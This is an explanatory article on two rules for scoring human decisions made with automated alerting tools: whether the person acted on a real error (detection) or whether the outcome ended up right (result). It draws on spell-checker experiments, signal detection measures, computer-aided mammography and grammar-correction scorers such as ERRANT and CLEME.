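# Result-based and detection-based scoring of human decisions made with automated alerts

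## Alerting tools, the people who use them, and the four kinds of decision

Result-based scoring and detection-based scoring are two rules for judging the decisions of people who work with automated alerts. Result-based scoring counts a decision as correct if the result is right. Detection-based scoring counts it as correct if the person acted on a real error or target, whatever the result. Evaluators need a rule like these to measure how well a person works with an alerting tool, which is software that marks possible targets (misspelled words in a text, possible cancers in an X-ray) and leaves the decision to the person.

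### The tool and the person

*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) describes a pattern that spell-checkers, collision alarms in cars and airport luggage screening software all fit. The tool and the person both have access to the relevant information. The tool places marks, called prompts, on possible targets, and the person weighs the prompts against their own judgment and makes the final decision. Accepting a prompt means treating the marked place as a target, and rejecting it means leaving the place alone. The person can also act where there is no prompt, as when a writer corrects a word that the spell-checker did not mark.

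Each word in a text is either misspelled or correct, and the tool either prompts it or does not, which gives four outcomes. A prompt on a misspelled word is a true positive, and a prompt on a correct word is a false positive. A correct word left unmarked is a true negative, and a misspelled word left unmarked is a false negative. Sensitivity is the share of targets (here, misspelled words) that the tool prompts, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity is the share of non-targets that the tool leaves unmarked, or true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives.

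Designers can usually increase a tool's sensitivity or its specificity only by reducing the other. An alerting tool in effect estimates how likely something is to be a target and issues a prompt when the estimate passes a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more targets but produces more false prompts. The simulated spell-checker that Gadala and colleagues built for an experiment had two settings, one more sensitive than the other. In each of the easier passages, the experimenters had fixed the tool's behavior on 38 words, 13 of them misspelled. The more sensitive setting marked all 13 misspellings and 9 of the 25 correct words, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 64%. The other setting marked 7 misspellings and 3 correct words, for a sensitivity of 54% and a specificity of 88%, and made the same total number of errors, nine.

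These figures also depend on what counts as a decision. The passages averaged about 650 words, and counting every correctly spelled word would raise the 64% to almost 99%. The problem is worse for X-rays, because there is no natural way to count the places where a cancer is absent.

The person's decision is also given one of the four labels. A writer who corrects a misspelling that the tool missed makes a true positive decision where the tool's output was a false negative. One who leaves a wrongly marked word alone makes a true negative decision where the tool's output was a false positive. The two sets of labels are easy to confuse because a good tool and a competent user agree most of the time. But improving the tool's output can make the person's decisions worse. Gadala and colleagues give the example of a smoke alarm set to react to the faintest trace of smoke. It misses almost no fires,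 but it gives so many false alarms that people may learn to ignore it, which could put them in more danger than a less sensitive alarm would.

### Telling targets apart and being ready to act

People face the same trade-off. A radiologist who sends every patient for more tests will have a sensitivity of 100%, however well or badly he or she reads X-rays. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, offers a way to measure a person's ability to tell targets from non-targets separately from his or her readiness to answer "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that each item produces an impression of some strength in the person who examines it, and the person answers "yes, a target" when the impression is stronger than a criterion he or she has adopted. Targets make stronger impressions on average, but some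 non-targets look more suspicious than some targets, so any criterion will produce some errors.

The theory starts from two rates. The hit rate is the proportion of targets to which the person says yes, which is the same thing as sensitivity. The false-alarm rate is the proportion of non-targets to which the person says yes, or one minus specificity. From these come a measure of discrimination, d', and a measure of where the criterion lies, c:

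d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that proportion of the area to its left. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d' is therefore the distance, in standard deviations, between the average impression from a target and the average impression from a non-target. A d' of 0 means the person cannot tell targets from non-targets. The criterion c is the distance of the person's cutoff for saying yes from the neutral point midway between the two averages, and a negative value means the person leans toward saying yes.

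Stanislaw and Todorov give a worked case with a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085. The two z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d' is 2 and c is −0.5. If the same person became more cautious and moved the criterion to the neutral point, the hit rate would fall to 0.84 and the false-alarm rate to 0.16. This would change c to 0 and leave d' at 2. On a test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets, this person would go from 81% correct to 84% correct without getting better at telling targets from non-targets.

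In 1949, Garland, the president of the Radiological Society of North America, noted in an address to the society that radiologists sometimes disagreed about how to classify the same X-ray. The disagreement seemed mysterious until researchers found that part of it came from differing criteria. The remedy was to have radiologists read all the images once with a liberal criterion, then reread the positive ones with a conservative one.

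d' is independent of the criterion only if the impressions from targets and from non-targets both follow bell curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread especially doubtful. Testing it requires people to rate how sure they are, rather than just answer yes or no. A rate of exactly 0 or 1 is also a problem because its z value is infinite, as it would be for the sensitive spell-checker, with 13 hits out of 13. Analysts usually get around this with a small correction to the counts.

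### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Much of the research on how alerting tools affect people comes from screening mammography, the use of X-rays to find breast cancer early in women without symptoms. The specialists who examine the images, usually radiologists, are called readers. A reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests, known as the work-up, which may include more imaging and a biopsy. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German program, in which two radiologists independently read four images of each woman, two of each breast. If either finds the case suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist before anyone recalls her. In the United States, a single reader usually examines the images.

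Computer-aided detection adds an alerting tool to this work. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the typical procedure in *Computer Aided Detection*. The reader first interprets the mammogram as usual, then turns on the tool and checks whether any of its prompts, shown on a digitized copy of the images, mark something he or she overlooked. Finally, the reader revises the first assessment if there is reason to, and decides whether to recall the woman. In a later version of the ImageChecker, a widely used tool, the prompts were small symbols: a triangle for calcifications (specks of calcium), an asterisk for a mass or asymmetry, and a cross for a mass with calcifications.

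Such a tool has a narrow purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the original ImageChecker in June 1998. The agency's approval statement, in *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), describes a system that marks regions for the radiologist's attention after the initial reading, to reduce "observational oversights". The idea is that a reader who misses a cancer may not have noticed it, and would recognize it on a second look. The reader must still judge what the marked area is. Alberdi and colleagues write that computer-aided detection "is not meant to be a diagnostic tool", and the device's labeling warned users not to drop a finding of their own because the tool had failed to mark it.

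The designers put sensitivity first. The ImageChecker's published sensitivity was as high as 90%, and in one study it placed an average of 2.06 prompts on each case. Cancer is rare among screened women. The recent MASAI trial in Sweden found five or six cancers per 1,000 participants (summarized in Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025, *ESR Essentials*). At around two prompts per case, nearly every prompt a reader sees in ordinary screening will be false, so much of the skill in using the tool lies in rejecting what it marks.

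Readers have not always kept detection and diagnosis separate. Researchers recorded one reader using the older tool who would probably have let a case go without the prompt, but said "seeing the prompt I'll probably recall". That reader had already noticed the area and was using the prompt to decide what it was. Newer tools encourage this more openly. The AI product in *Efficacy of Mammographic Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection in Predicting Pathologic Complete Response* outlines or colors a suspicious area and gives it a score from 0 to 100%, where a higher score means cancer is more likely. Some systems also sort cases before anyone reads them. In MASAI, low-risk cases went to one reader and high-risk cases to two. Even so, Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Breast Imaging, treat all of these products as optional aids whose findings the radiologist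 may always overrule. Because a person still makes the final decision, that person's decision is the one that needs a label.

### Errors of commission and omission

Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that a tool can lead its user to make. An error of commission is following a wrong prompt, and an error of omission is missing something because the tool did not mark it. In mammography, a reader makes an error of commission by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt, and an error of omission by failing to recall a woman with cancer because no prompt fell on the cancer. The table lists the tool's labels beside the reader's, using the definitions Alberdi and colleagues applied when scoring whole cases.

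| The woman | What the tool does | Tool's label | What the reader does | Reader's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | Prompts the cancer | True positive | Recalls | True positive |
| Has cancer | Prompts the cancer | True positive | Does not recall | False negative |
| Has cancer | Places no prompt, or prompts only other areas | False negative | Recalls | True positive |
| Has cancer | Places no prompt, or prompts only other areas | False negative | Does not recall | False negative (possible omission error) |
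| Has no cancer | Places any prompt | False positive | Recalls | False positive (possible commission error) |
| Has no cancer | Places any prompt | False positive | Does not recall | True negative |
| Has no cancer | Places no prompt | True negative | Recalls | False positive |
| Has no cancer | Places no prompt | True negative | Does not recall | True negative |

Both kinds of error are called "possible" because each implies that the tool caused the mistake. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer might also have missed it without the tool. Finding out requires comparing people who have the tool with people who do not.

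*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes such a comparison. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, watching gauges and a map and pressing buttons when certain events occurred. Half had an automated aid that announced the events, and they knew that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. That gap is good evidence of omission errors, since both groups could read the gauges and the map. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was right most of the time.

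Alberdi and colleagues found something similar among mammogram readers. They gave two comparable groups the same images, including many cancers that the tool missed, and showed the prompts to only one group. In cancer cases where the tool placed no prompts at all, readers with the tool recalled 33% of the women, compared with 54% for readers without it. The difference is large, though some doubt remains because the groups were made up of different people.

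All of these numbers depend on choices about what to count. In the table, the tool gets a true positive on a woman with cancer only if a prompt falls on the cancer, whereas the reader gets one for recalling her, even if the reader suspected a harmless area in the other breast. Skitka did not count an omission error when a student pressed the wrong button after an unannounced event, because any response showed awareness of the event.

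The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance for manufacturers of detection tools, uses the term "scoring" for matching a reader's interpretation to the truth. It advises manufacturers to describe their scoring method and finalize it before the study begins. It lists several methods, including the overlap between the reader's mark and the true lesion, the position of the mark's center, and the judgment of reviewing readers, but does not choose among them. Sensitivity, specificity, d' and c cannot settle the choice either, because they are all calculated from decisions already sorted into right and wrong. The evaluator therefore still needs a rule for when to call the person's decision correct.

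## Two definitions of a correct decision

Gadala and colleagues used two such rules in their spell-checker experiment. Their tool highlighted words without suggesting replacements, so participants had to decide whether a word was wrong and then work out the right spelling themselves. Sometimes they replaced a real misspelling with another mistake, or changed a correct word to another correct word. The label for these decisions depends on whether the evaluator looks at the original word or its replacement.

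### The two criteria

Under the Correct Detection criterion, changing a misspelled word is a true positive, even if the new version is wrong, and changing a correct word is a false positive, even if the new version is right. Under the Correct Result criterion, changing a misspelled word is a true positive only if the new word is correctly spelled and appropriate, and changing a correct word is a false positive only if the new word is misspelled.

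In these definitions, "misspelled" covers both words that do not exist in English and real words that do not fit the context, such as "there" in place of "their". In Gadala and colleagues' example of a failed repair, a participant sees "ellicit" in a sentence that needs "illicit" and changes it to "elicit". The new word is in the dictionary, but it means to draw something out, so it still counts as misspelled. The decision is a true positive under detection-based scoring because the original word needed correcting, but a false negative under result-based scoring because the word is still wrong.

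Their example of a harmless change is "preventive" changed to "preventative". Both words are acceptable, so the text is no worse afterward. The decision is a false positive under detection-based scoring, because there was nothing to correct, but it is not an error under result-based scoring. The Correct Result criterion sometimes requires judgment, as in their second example, where "afflict" is changed to "affect". The words differ in meaning, so someone has to decide whether the sentence still works with the milder one.

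*Automation Bias* (Gadala, 2017), the doctoral thesis that first reported the experiment, made the same distinction using the terms "correct action" and "correct result". It called a failed repair, such as changing "cite" to "site" where the sentence needed "sight", an "attempted" true positive. Many of the failed repairs looked like guesses. It called a harmless change, such as "incidence" to "incidents", an "acceptable" false positive.

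The thesis also describes "acceptable" true positives, in which a participant replaced a misspelled word with a different word that suited the sentence. One participant wrote "agent" where the expected correction was "sergeant", and another wrote "commitment" where it was "continuance". These decisions are right by both criteria because the original word was wrong and the new one is fine. However, scoring with an answer key that lists only the expected spelling would count them as failed repairs.

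### The six possible cases

A word is misspelled or correct at the start, the person leaves it or changes it, and it is wrong or right at the end. A word left alone stays as it was, so only six of the eight combinations are possible, and the table lists them. Gadala and colleagues define only the true and false positives, and the remaining labels follow from those definitions.

| At the start | The person | At the end | Example | By Correct Detection | By Correct Result |
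|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled | Leaves it | Wrong | "ellicit" stays | False negative | False negative |
| Misspelled | Changes it | Right (repair) | "ellicit" becomes "illicit" | True positive | True positive |
| Misspelled | Changes it | Wrong (failed repair) | "ellicit" becomes "elicit" | **True positive** | **False negative** |
| Correct | Leaves it | Right | "preventive" stays | True negative | True negative |
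| Correct | Changes it | Right (harmless change) | "preventive" becomes "preventative" | **False positive** | **True negative (no error)** |
| Correct | Changes it | Wrong (damage) | "their" becomes "there" | False positive | False positive |

The criteria disagree only about failed repairs and harmless changes. A harmless change can count as a "true negative" because it leaves no error and the word must still be counted among those that were correct at the start, although the name is odd for a case where the person acted.

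A little algebra shows how the disagreement affects the usual measures. Among the misspelled words, let L be the number left alone, R the number repaired and F the number of failed repairs. Among the correct words, let K be the number kept, H the number of harmless changes and D the number damaged. Then:

Sensitivity by detection = (R + F) / (L + R + F)

Sensitivity by result = R / (L + R + F)

False-positive rate by detection = (H + D) / (K + H + D)

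False-positive rate by result = D / (K + H + D)

The denominators are the same under both criteria because the number of misspelled words in the text does not depend on what the person does. Sensitivity by detection therefore equals sensitivity by result plus the share of misspelled words that end as failed repairs. The false-positive rate by detection equals the rate by result plus the share of correct words that undergo harmless changes, so specificity by detection is never higher than specificity by result.

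For total errors, the terms partly cancel:

Errors by detection = L + H + D

Errors by result = L + F + D

Difference = H − F

A person who makes as many harmless changes as failed repairs has the same total number of errors under both criteria. But detection-based scoring counts more false positives and fewer false negatives than result-based scoring. A study that reports only total errors would not show this difference.

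The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both at least as high under detection scoring as under result scoring, and the response criterion c falls when either rate rises. Detection scoring therefore always makes a person look at least as ready to say "yes, a target" as result scoring does. The value of d' can differ in either direction, because failed repairs lower it under result scoring and harmless changes raise it.

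### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A person checks 60 words, of which 20 are misspelled. The person leaves 5 of the misspelled words alone, repairs 12 and replaces 3 with other errors. Of the 40 correct words, the person leaves 34 alone, makes harmless changes to 4 and damages 2.

| Measure | Correct Detection | Correct Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 12 + 3 = 15 | 12 |
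| False negatives | 5 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
| False positives | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 |
| True negatives | 34 | 34 + 4 = 38 |
| Sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Total errors | 11 | 10 |
| d' | 1.71 | 1.90 |
| c | 0.18 | 0.70 |

The totals differ by one error, which matches the formula (4 − 3 = 1). If one of the harmless changes had been damage instead, both totals would be 11. The detection column would still have 5 false negatives and 6 false positives, and the result column would have 8 false negatives and 3 false positives.

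The person's c is 0.70 when scored by result, which suggests reluctance to change the text, but 0.18, close to neutral, when scored by detection. Both values come from the same responses, in which the person changed 21 of the 60 words. The person seems more cautious when scored by result because that method doesn't count 7 of the changes as "yes" answers, 3 because they failed and 4 because they did no harm.

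The two criteria are also easy to mix by accident. In an early list of measures, Gadala's thesis defines true positives as the misspelled words a participant changes, and false negatives as the misspelled words a participant fails to fix. A misspelled word that is changed but not fixed fits both definitions. In the invented example, this would give 15 true positives and 8 false negatives, or 23 decisions about 20 words. The thesis later distinguishes action from result and limits its analysis to results, but a reader with only the list could not tell what the thesis's sensitivity figures meant.

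### Noticing an error and knowing how to fix it

The person in the example has a d' of 1.90 when scored by result and 1.71 when scored by detection. In editing, changing a word is the "yes" answer of signal detection theory. The hit rate by result leaves out every "yes" that the person followed with a wrong spelling, and the false-alarm rate leaves out every "yes" that did no harm. Both rates therefore depend on what the person typed after answering, so the higher d' is not evidence of a better ability to tell misspelled words from correct ones.

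Two more invented people both change the same 15 of the 20 misspelled words and the same 6 of the 40 correct ones. One is a good speller, who repairs all 15 errors and damages only 1 correct word. The other is a poor speller, who repairs 6 errors and damages 4 correct words. Because they changed the same words, detection-based scoring gives both a d' of 1.71. Result-based scoring gives the good speller a d' of 2.63 and the poor speller 0.76.

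Spelling knowledge still has some influence on detection scores, because someone who does not know how a word is spelled will often fail to see that it is wrong. But here the lack of knowledge affects the judgment of whether the word is an error, which is what d' is supposed to measure.

For the misspelled words, a simple formula separates the two steps:

P(repaired) = P(detected) × P(repaired given detected)

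Here, "detected" means that the person changed the word, as in the Correct Detection criterion. The formula holds because nobody can repair a word without changing it. In the first example, the person detected 75% of the errors and repaired 80% of those, which gives a result-based sensitivity of 60%. The same sensitivity could also come from someone who changed every misspelled word and repaired 60% of them, or from someone who changed only 60% and repaired them all.

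Gadala and colleagues describe two hypotheses from the psychology of spelling that correspond to these steps. People may leave a misspelling uncorrected because they fail to detect it (the "processing deficit" hypothesis) or because they do not know the correct spelling (the "knowledge deficit" hypothesis). A dictation test, in which people type words they hear, measures whether they know the spellings without requiring them to search for errors. Gadala's thesis cites earlier work in which people overlooked misspellings of words they knew how to spell, so people who score well on dictation may still miss errors.

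The difference matters when judging an alerting tool. A tool that only highlights words can draw a person's attention to "stationary" where "stationery" belongs, but it does not show the correct word. Gadala therefore predicted that weaker spellers would gain little from prompts on difficult homophones (words that sound alike). Result scoring alone could make such prompts look useless even if they had drawn people's attention to the right words. Whether that counts as a success depends on the purpose, because detecting an error does not help readers of the finished text if the error is still there.

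Comparing tools by P(repaired given detected) also requires care. Suppose a more sensitive tool leads the person in the first example to change the 5 misspelled words they previously left alone, but they repair only 1 of them. Detection rises from 75% to 100%, and the share of all errors repaired rises from 60% to 65%. But the share repaired among those detected falls from 80% to 65%. It falls because the tool has added harder words to the group of detected errors, not because the person has become a worse speller.

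Similarly, the chance of damaging a correct word is the chance of changing it times the chance that the change does damage. In the first example, the person changed 15% of the correct words and damaged a third of those, so 5% of the correct words were damaged. A good speller can therefore make many unnecessary changes and still have a low false-positive rate by result.

### Scoring detection and correction in grammar software

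Computational linguists face the same choice when they test programs that correct grammar. They score the program's decisions instead of a person's, and human annotators supply the right answers. *Problems in Evaluating Grammatical Error Detection Systems* (Chodorow, Dickinson and colleagues, 2012) sets out a scheme that compares what the writer wrote, what the annotator would write and what the system produced. If the annotator disagrees with the writer, there is an error. The system then scores a true positive if it gives the annotator's answer and a false negative if it keeps the writer's version.

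The difficult case is a failed repair, in which the writer, the annotator and the system each give a different preposition. For detection, Chodorow and colleagues count it as a true positive, as the Correct Detection criterion does. For correction, they count it as both a false positive, because the system changed the writer's preposition, and a false negative, because it did not produce the annotator's.

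A system that correctly detects an error can fail to repair it only when there are at least three possible answers, as with prepositions or spelling. A comma is either present or absent at any point in a sentence, so a system that correctly detects a comma error can change it in only one way, and that change repairs it.

*HOO 2012* (Dale, Anisimoff and Narroway, 2012) shows how much detection and correction can differ in practice. It reports on a competition in which 14 teams tested programs on English exam scripts by non-native speakers. The test scripts contained 453 annotated errors in prepositions and determiners (words such as "a" and "the"). The organizers gave separate scores for detection, recognition and correction. Detection required a system to find that something was wrong, recognition required it to identify the exact extent and type of the error, and correction required it to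 offer the annotator's correction.

The table covers four teams whose detection and correction scores came from the same run of their program. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the last column uses the formula from the spelling example.

| Team | Errors detected | Errors corrected | Corrected, as a share of detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| National University of Singapore | 120 (26.5%) | 95 (21.0%) | 79% |
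| NAIST, Japan | 127 (28.0%) | 93 (20.5%) | 73% |
| Technische Universität Darmstadt | 141 (31.1%) | 19 (4.2%) | 13% |
| Korea University | 223 (49.2%) | 70 (15.5%) | 31% |

The Darmstadt program detected more errors than the programs from Singapore and NAIST, but corrected about a fifth as many as they did. Its recognition score was 19.2%, so it fell short both in identifying the errors exactly and in choosing the correction. The Korean program detected the most errors of the four, but only 4.6% of the places it flagged were real errors.

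Researchers in this field usually report precision, the share of a system's changes that are correct, and sensitivity, which they call "recall" (unrelated to recalling a patient). They generally don't report specificity or d' because both require a count of true negatives. An error may cover one word or several, so there is no obvious number of non-errors in a sentence. Most scoring programs avoid this problem by comparing edits, each of which replaces one stretch of text with another.

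*Grammatical Error Correction* (2022), a survey of the field, describes how the widely used MaxMatch scorer does this. A system edit that matches one of the annotator's edits is a true positive. An unmatched system edit is a false positive, and an unmatched annotator edit is a false negative. A failed repair counts as both a false positive and a false negative, because neither the system's edit nor the annotator's has a match.

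ERRANT, the Grammatical Error Annotation Toolkit, follows the same convention. *Chinese Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) calls its scoring program a "de facto standard", and *Grammatical Error Correction Evaluation by Optimally Transporting Edit Representation* (2026) still uses ERRANT as the representative scorer that compares edits. According to its documentation on PyPI (*ERRANT v3.0.2*), the program scores correction by default, but a user can set it to score detection instead, which ignores what the system wrote in place of the error. The same output can therefore receive two quite different sensitivities, depending on the setting.

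Correction scoring in this field penalizes failed repairs more than the Correct Result criterion does. The Correct Result criterion treats a failed repair the same as an error left alone, as one false negative. Under the convention that MaxMatch and ERRANT use, a failed repair also counts as a false positive. The extra penalty may be justified if a wrong correction is more harmful than no correction, perhaps because the user will trust it. The survey reports that researchers commonly give precision twice the weight of sensitivity, because they generally consider precision more important than correcting every error.

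Ye, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CLEME*, object to counting a wrong correction twice. In one of their examples, the source text has "compared for the last century", a system changes "for" to "between", and the annotators want "to" or "with". ERRANT records both a false positive and a false negative. CLEME, the scoring method they propose, records only the false positive, because the system did try to correct the error. They argue that ERRANT overstates how many errors systems miss.

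The objection is reasonable if "false negative" means an error the system failed to notice. But not counting failed repairs as false negatives also raises sensitivity. The table shows the first invented example counted all four ways, on the assumption that the annotators did not list the harmless changes as acceptable. ERRANT and CLEME therefore count those changes as false positives.

| Way of counting | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Sensitivity | Precision |
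|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Detection | 15 | 5 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Correct Result | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| ERRANT, correction | 12 | 8 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| CLEME | 12 | 5 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

CLEME's count excludes the 3 failed repairs from the sensitivity calculation, so sensitivity becomes 12 out of 17. If the person had also tried and failed to repair the 5 errors left alone, sensitivity would rise to 12 out of 12, even though the text would still contain 8 of the 20 errors. The failed attempts would lower precision from 0.57 to 0.46, but a perfect sensitivity for correction would still be misleading.

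A later version of the method, *CLEME2.0* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024), divides the errors in a text into those the system corrected, those it corrected wrongly and those it left alone. In the invented example, these shares would be 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25. The first share is sensitivity by result, and the sum of the first two is sensitivity by detection. A fourth score, for "over-correction", is the share of all changes that the annotators did not think necessary, or 6 out of 21 in the example. It counts both harmless and damaging changes.

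CLEME2.0 combines the four scores into one, using weights its designers chose by searching for the best values. For whole collections of text, the weight is 0.35 on wrong corrections and 0.15 on errors left alone, so a wrong correction is penalized more than a missed one. The evidence that this matches human opinion is mixed. When Ye and colleagues compared scores with human rankings of correction systems, the average Pearson correlation (which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line) was 0.775, up from 0.635 for the earlier CLEME. The rank correlation, which considers only the order of the systems, was essentially unchanged, at 0.753 for CLEME2.0 and 0.761 for CLEME. These correlations are for versions that don't weight edits by importance.

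### When the answer key is incomplete

Harmless changes are more of a problem for grammar software than failed repairs are, because someone has to list the acceptable answers in advance. In the HOO competition, the original annotation allowed only one correction for each error. A system that fixed an error in another acceptable way therefore received credit for detection but not for correction, just like a system whose repair failed. If the annotator had overlooked the error, the system received a false positive for correcting it.

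After the teams submitted their results, the organizers invited them to propose changes to the answer key, and acted on 205 of 357 requests. Although the Singapore program had not changed, its detection sensitivity rose from 26.5% to 31.1%, its correction sensitivity from 21.0% to 27.3%, and the share of detected errors that it corrected from 79% to 88%. Dale and colleagues also found that teams with more successful requests tended to gain more, and suggested that the original scores might be better for comparing the teams.

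Annotators can disagree even about whether a word was wrong at the start. Ye, Li and colleagues examined 1,312 sentences that ten people had each corrected. They repeatedly compared one person's edits with those of the other nine. About 91% of the edits were in places where at least one of the others had also made a change, but nearly 8% were in places that all nine had left alone. Those edits might be harmless changes or repairs of errors that nine people missed. A scoring program that uses the nine people's edits as the answer key will count all of them as false positives.

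Chodorow and colleagues describe a way to handle such disagreement by scoring each decision in fractions. If 80% of judges consider a phrase an error and the system flags it, the system receives 0.8 of a true positive and 0.2 of a false positive. This helps assess whether there was an error to detect, but the quality of the replacement needs a separate judgment. *Assessing the Efficacy of Grammar Error Correction* (2024) separated the two tasks by using ERRANT to score corrections and having two human annotators compare the errors that people had found with those that the system had found.

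The score also depends on how much is counted as one decision. In one sentence that Ye, Li and colleagues discuss, the writer put "causing firghtenning affects in", and the system corrected only the spelling of "frightening". Counted word by word, the system made one repair and missed at least one error, since "affects" should be "effects". CLEME treats the whole phrase as a single unit because the annotators rewrote all of it, and it counts the same edit as a failed repair because the result does not match their version. The six cases assume that the evaluator has already settled where one decision ends and the next begins, which is easy for separate misspelled words in a prepared passage but harder for a phrase with several connected errors or an X-ray with more than one suspicious area.

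## What the choice of definition changed in a spell-checker experiment

Gadala and colleagues avoided most of these counting problems by writing the passages themselves and deciding in advance which words to misspell. They wanted to know whether a tool's best alerting threshold depends on the user's ability and the difficulty of the task. They scored the same edits by both criteria, and some of their statistical tests gave different results depending on the criterion.

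### The design

Forty-seven people, most of them students, each edited four passages. The two easy passages were advice on saving a wet phone and a business letter about a faulty pushchair, and the two difficult ones were about malaria and the habits of effective people. Participants had 6 minutes for each easy passage and 9 for each difficult one. Gadala chose these limits so that even weak spellers could finish reading but would still feel hurried.

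The tool prompted participants by highlighting words in red. Participants could change any word, highlighted or not, by clicking on it and typing a new version, so "accepting" a prompt meant changing a highlighted word. The instructions warned that the tool could miss mistakes or highlight correct words.

Each participant edited one easy and one difficult passage with the tool at a sensitive threshold, and the other two with the tool at a more specific one. The experimenters presented the two settings as different tools and varied the order. In each difficult passage, they decided in advance how the tool would treat 38 words, 17 of them misspelled. At the sensitive setting, the tool marked all 17 misspellings and 12 of the 21 correct words. At the specific setting, it marked 10 misspellings and 5 correct words. The tool made the same number of errors at both settings, 12 per difficult passage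 and nine per easy passage.

The sensitive setting's extra prompts on real errors were mostly on homophones. In an easy passage, it marked six misspellings that the specific setting missed, and five of them were homophones. In a difficult passage, five of the seven extra misspellings it marked were homophones. Because the tool offered no corrections, users might well fail to fix these words even after a prompt. Gadala also made the other misspellings hard to fix by guessing, mostly by swapping letter patterns that people often confuse ("disbeleive") instead of imitating typing errors.

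The first of the experiment's two measures of ability was a 30-word dictation test, on which scores ranged from 9 to 30 with a mean of 21.3. Many participants misheard the recordings, so the test was an imperfect measure of spelling. Gadala gave them credit for correctly spelling a different word, such as "wonderful" for "rendezvous" or "Japanese" for "jeopardy", because there was no way to know whether they could have spelled the right one.

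The second measure, editing ability, was the total number of errors a participant left or introduced in all four passages, counted by the Correct Result criterion. The two measures were closely related (r = 0.765), but editing ability also reflects how well a person searches a text and resists false prompts.

### The findings under each criterion

When scored by result, participants averaged 6.79 errors on the easy passages at the sensitive threshold and 7.47 at the specific one. On the difficult passages, they averaged 11.6 and 12.0. Most of these errors were misspellings that were still wrong at the end. The words the experimenters had set in the four passages included 60 misspellings. The weaker spellers on the dictation test averaged 36.4 false negatives, compared with 23.0 for the stronger spellers. The two groups had almost the same average number of false positives, 7.6 and 7.3.

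Gadala and colleagues proposed two hypotheses. The first was that more able users would do best at one threshold and less able users at the other, which is called an interaction between ability and threshold. The second was that this interaction would change with the difficulty of the passage, which is called a three-way interaction. The table shows the tests of both hypotheses. A larger F means a stronger pattern relative to the random variation in the data, and p is the probability of a pattern at least that strong if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if p is below .05.

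| Interaction tested | Measure of ability | By Correct Result | By Correct Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability and threshold, easy passages | Dictation | F = 2.86, p = .098 | F = 0.72, p = .40 |
| Ability and threshold, easy passages | Editing | **F = 4.46, p = .040** | F = 2.59, p = .114 |
| Ability and threshold, difficult passages | Dictation | F = 1.07, p = .308 | F = 2.24, p = .142 |
| Ability and threshold, difficult passages | Editing | F = 0.39, p = .536 | F = 1.68, p = .202 |
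| Ability, threshold and difficulty | Dictation | **F = 4.62, p = .037** | **F = 4.59, p = .038** |
| Ability, threshold and difficulty | Editing | F = 3.97, p = .052 | **F = 6.64, p = .013** |

Only one test of the first hypothesis was significant, the one that used editing ability on the easy passages with result-based scoring. Better editors made fewer errors at the sensitive threshold, and weaker editors made fewer at the specific one. The same test was not significant with detection-based scoring. For the second hypothesis, the scoring method made almost no difference when ability was measured by dictation. When ability was measured by editing, the detection-based score was significant and the result-based score narrowly missed significance.

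The largest practical effect that Gadala and colleagues report is also on the easy passages. Among the better editors, the number of errors by result differed by 30% between the two thresholds, with fewer errors at the sensitive one (p = .002). Across all participants, the average on these passages was only 9% lower at the sensitive threshold.

### Whether the criterion made the difference

Gadala and colleagues conclude that the choice between Correct Result and Correct Detection "can change results". The choice did change whether two of the six comparisons were significant at the .05 level, but it is much less clear that the threshold's effect on people's errors differs between the two criteria.

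Only one of the eight tests of the first hypothesis was significant, with a p of .040. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, the chance of getting at least one p below .05 would be about 34%. The true chance is probably lower because the tests reuse the same edits. But the usual strict correction for eight tests would require a p below about .006, and .040 is far above that. The second hypothesis has stronger support, with three of four tests significant and the fourth at .052, although these are four versions of one test on the same people and so don't confirm it separately.

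The contrast between p = .040 and p = .114 also does not establish that the criterion matters, because one result can be significant and another not significant when the difference between them is small enough to be chance. The difference itself has to be tested. This is fairly easy because a person's total by detection is the total by result plus H − F, the number of harmless changes minus the number of failed repairs. The interaction by detection is therefore the interaction by result plus any interaction in H − F. Running the same analysis on H − F would show directly whether the scoring rule changed the finding. Neither the 2021 report nor the thesis includes such a test.

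The published figures allow a rough check. With 47 people, an F of 4.46 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.30 between editing ability and the difference in a person's errors between the two thresholds, and an F of 2.59 corresponds to about 0.23. Assuming that both patterns run in the same direction, a standard test for comparing correlations from the same people would find this gap significant only if the threshold differences by result and by detection correlated at more than about 0.97. The two error totals correlated at 0.952, and the threshold differences probably correlate less strongly, because taking a difference removes much of what the two scores share. So the gap between p-values of .040 and .114 is weak evidence that the criterion mattered.

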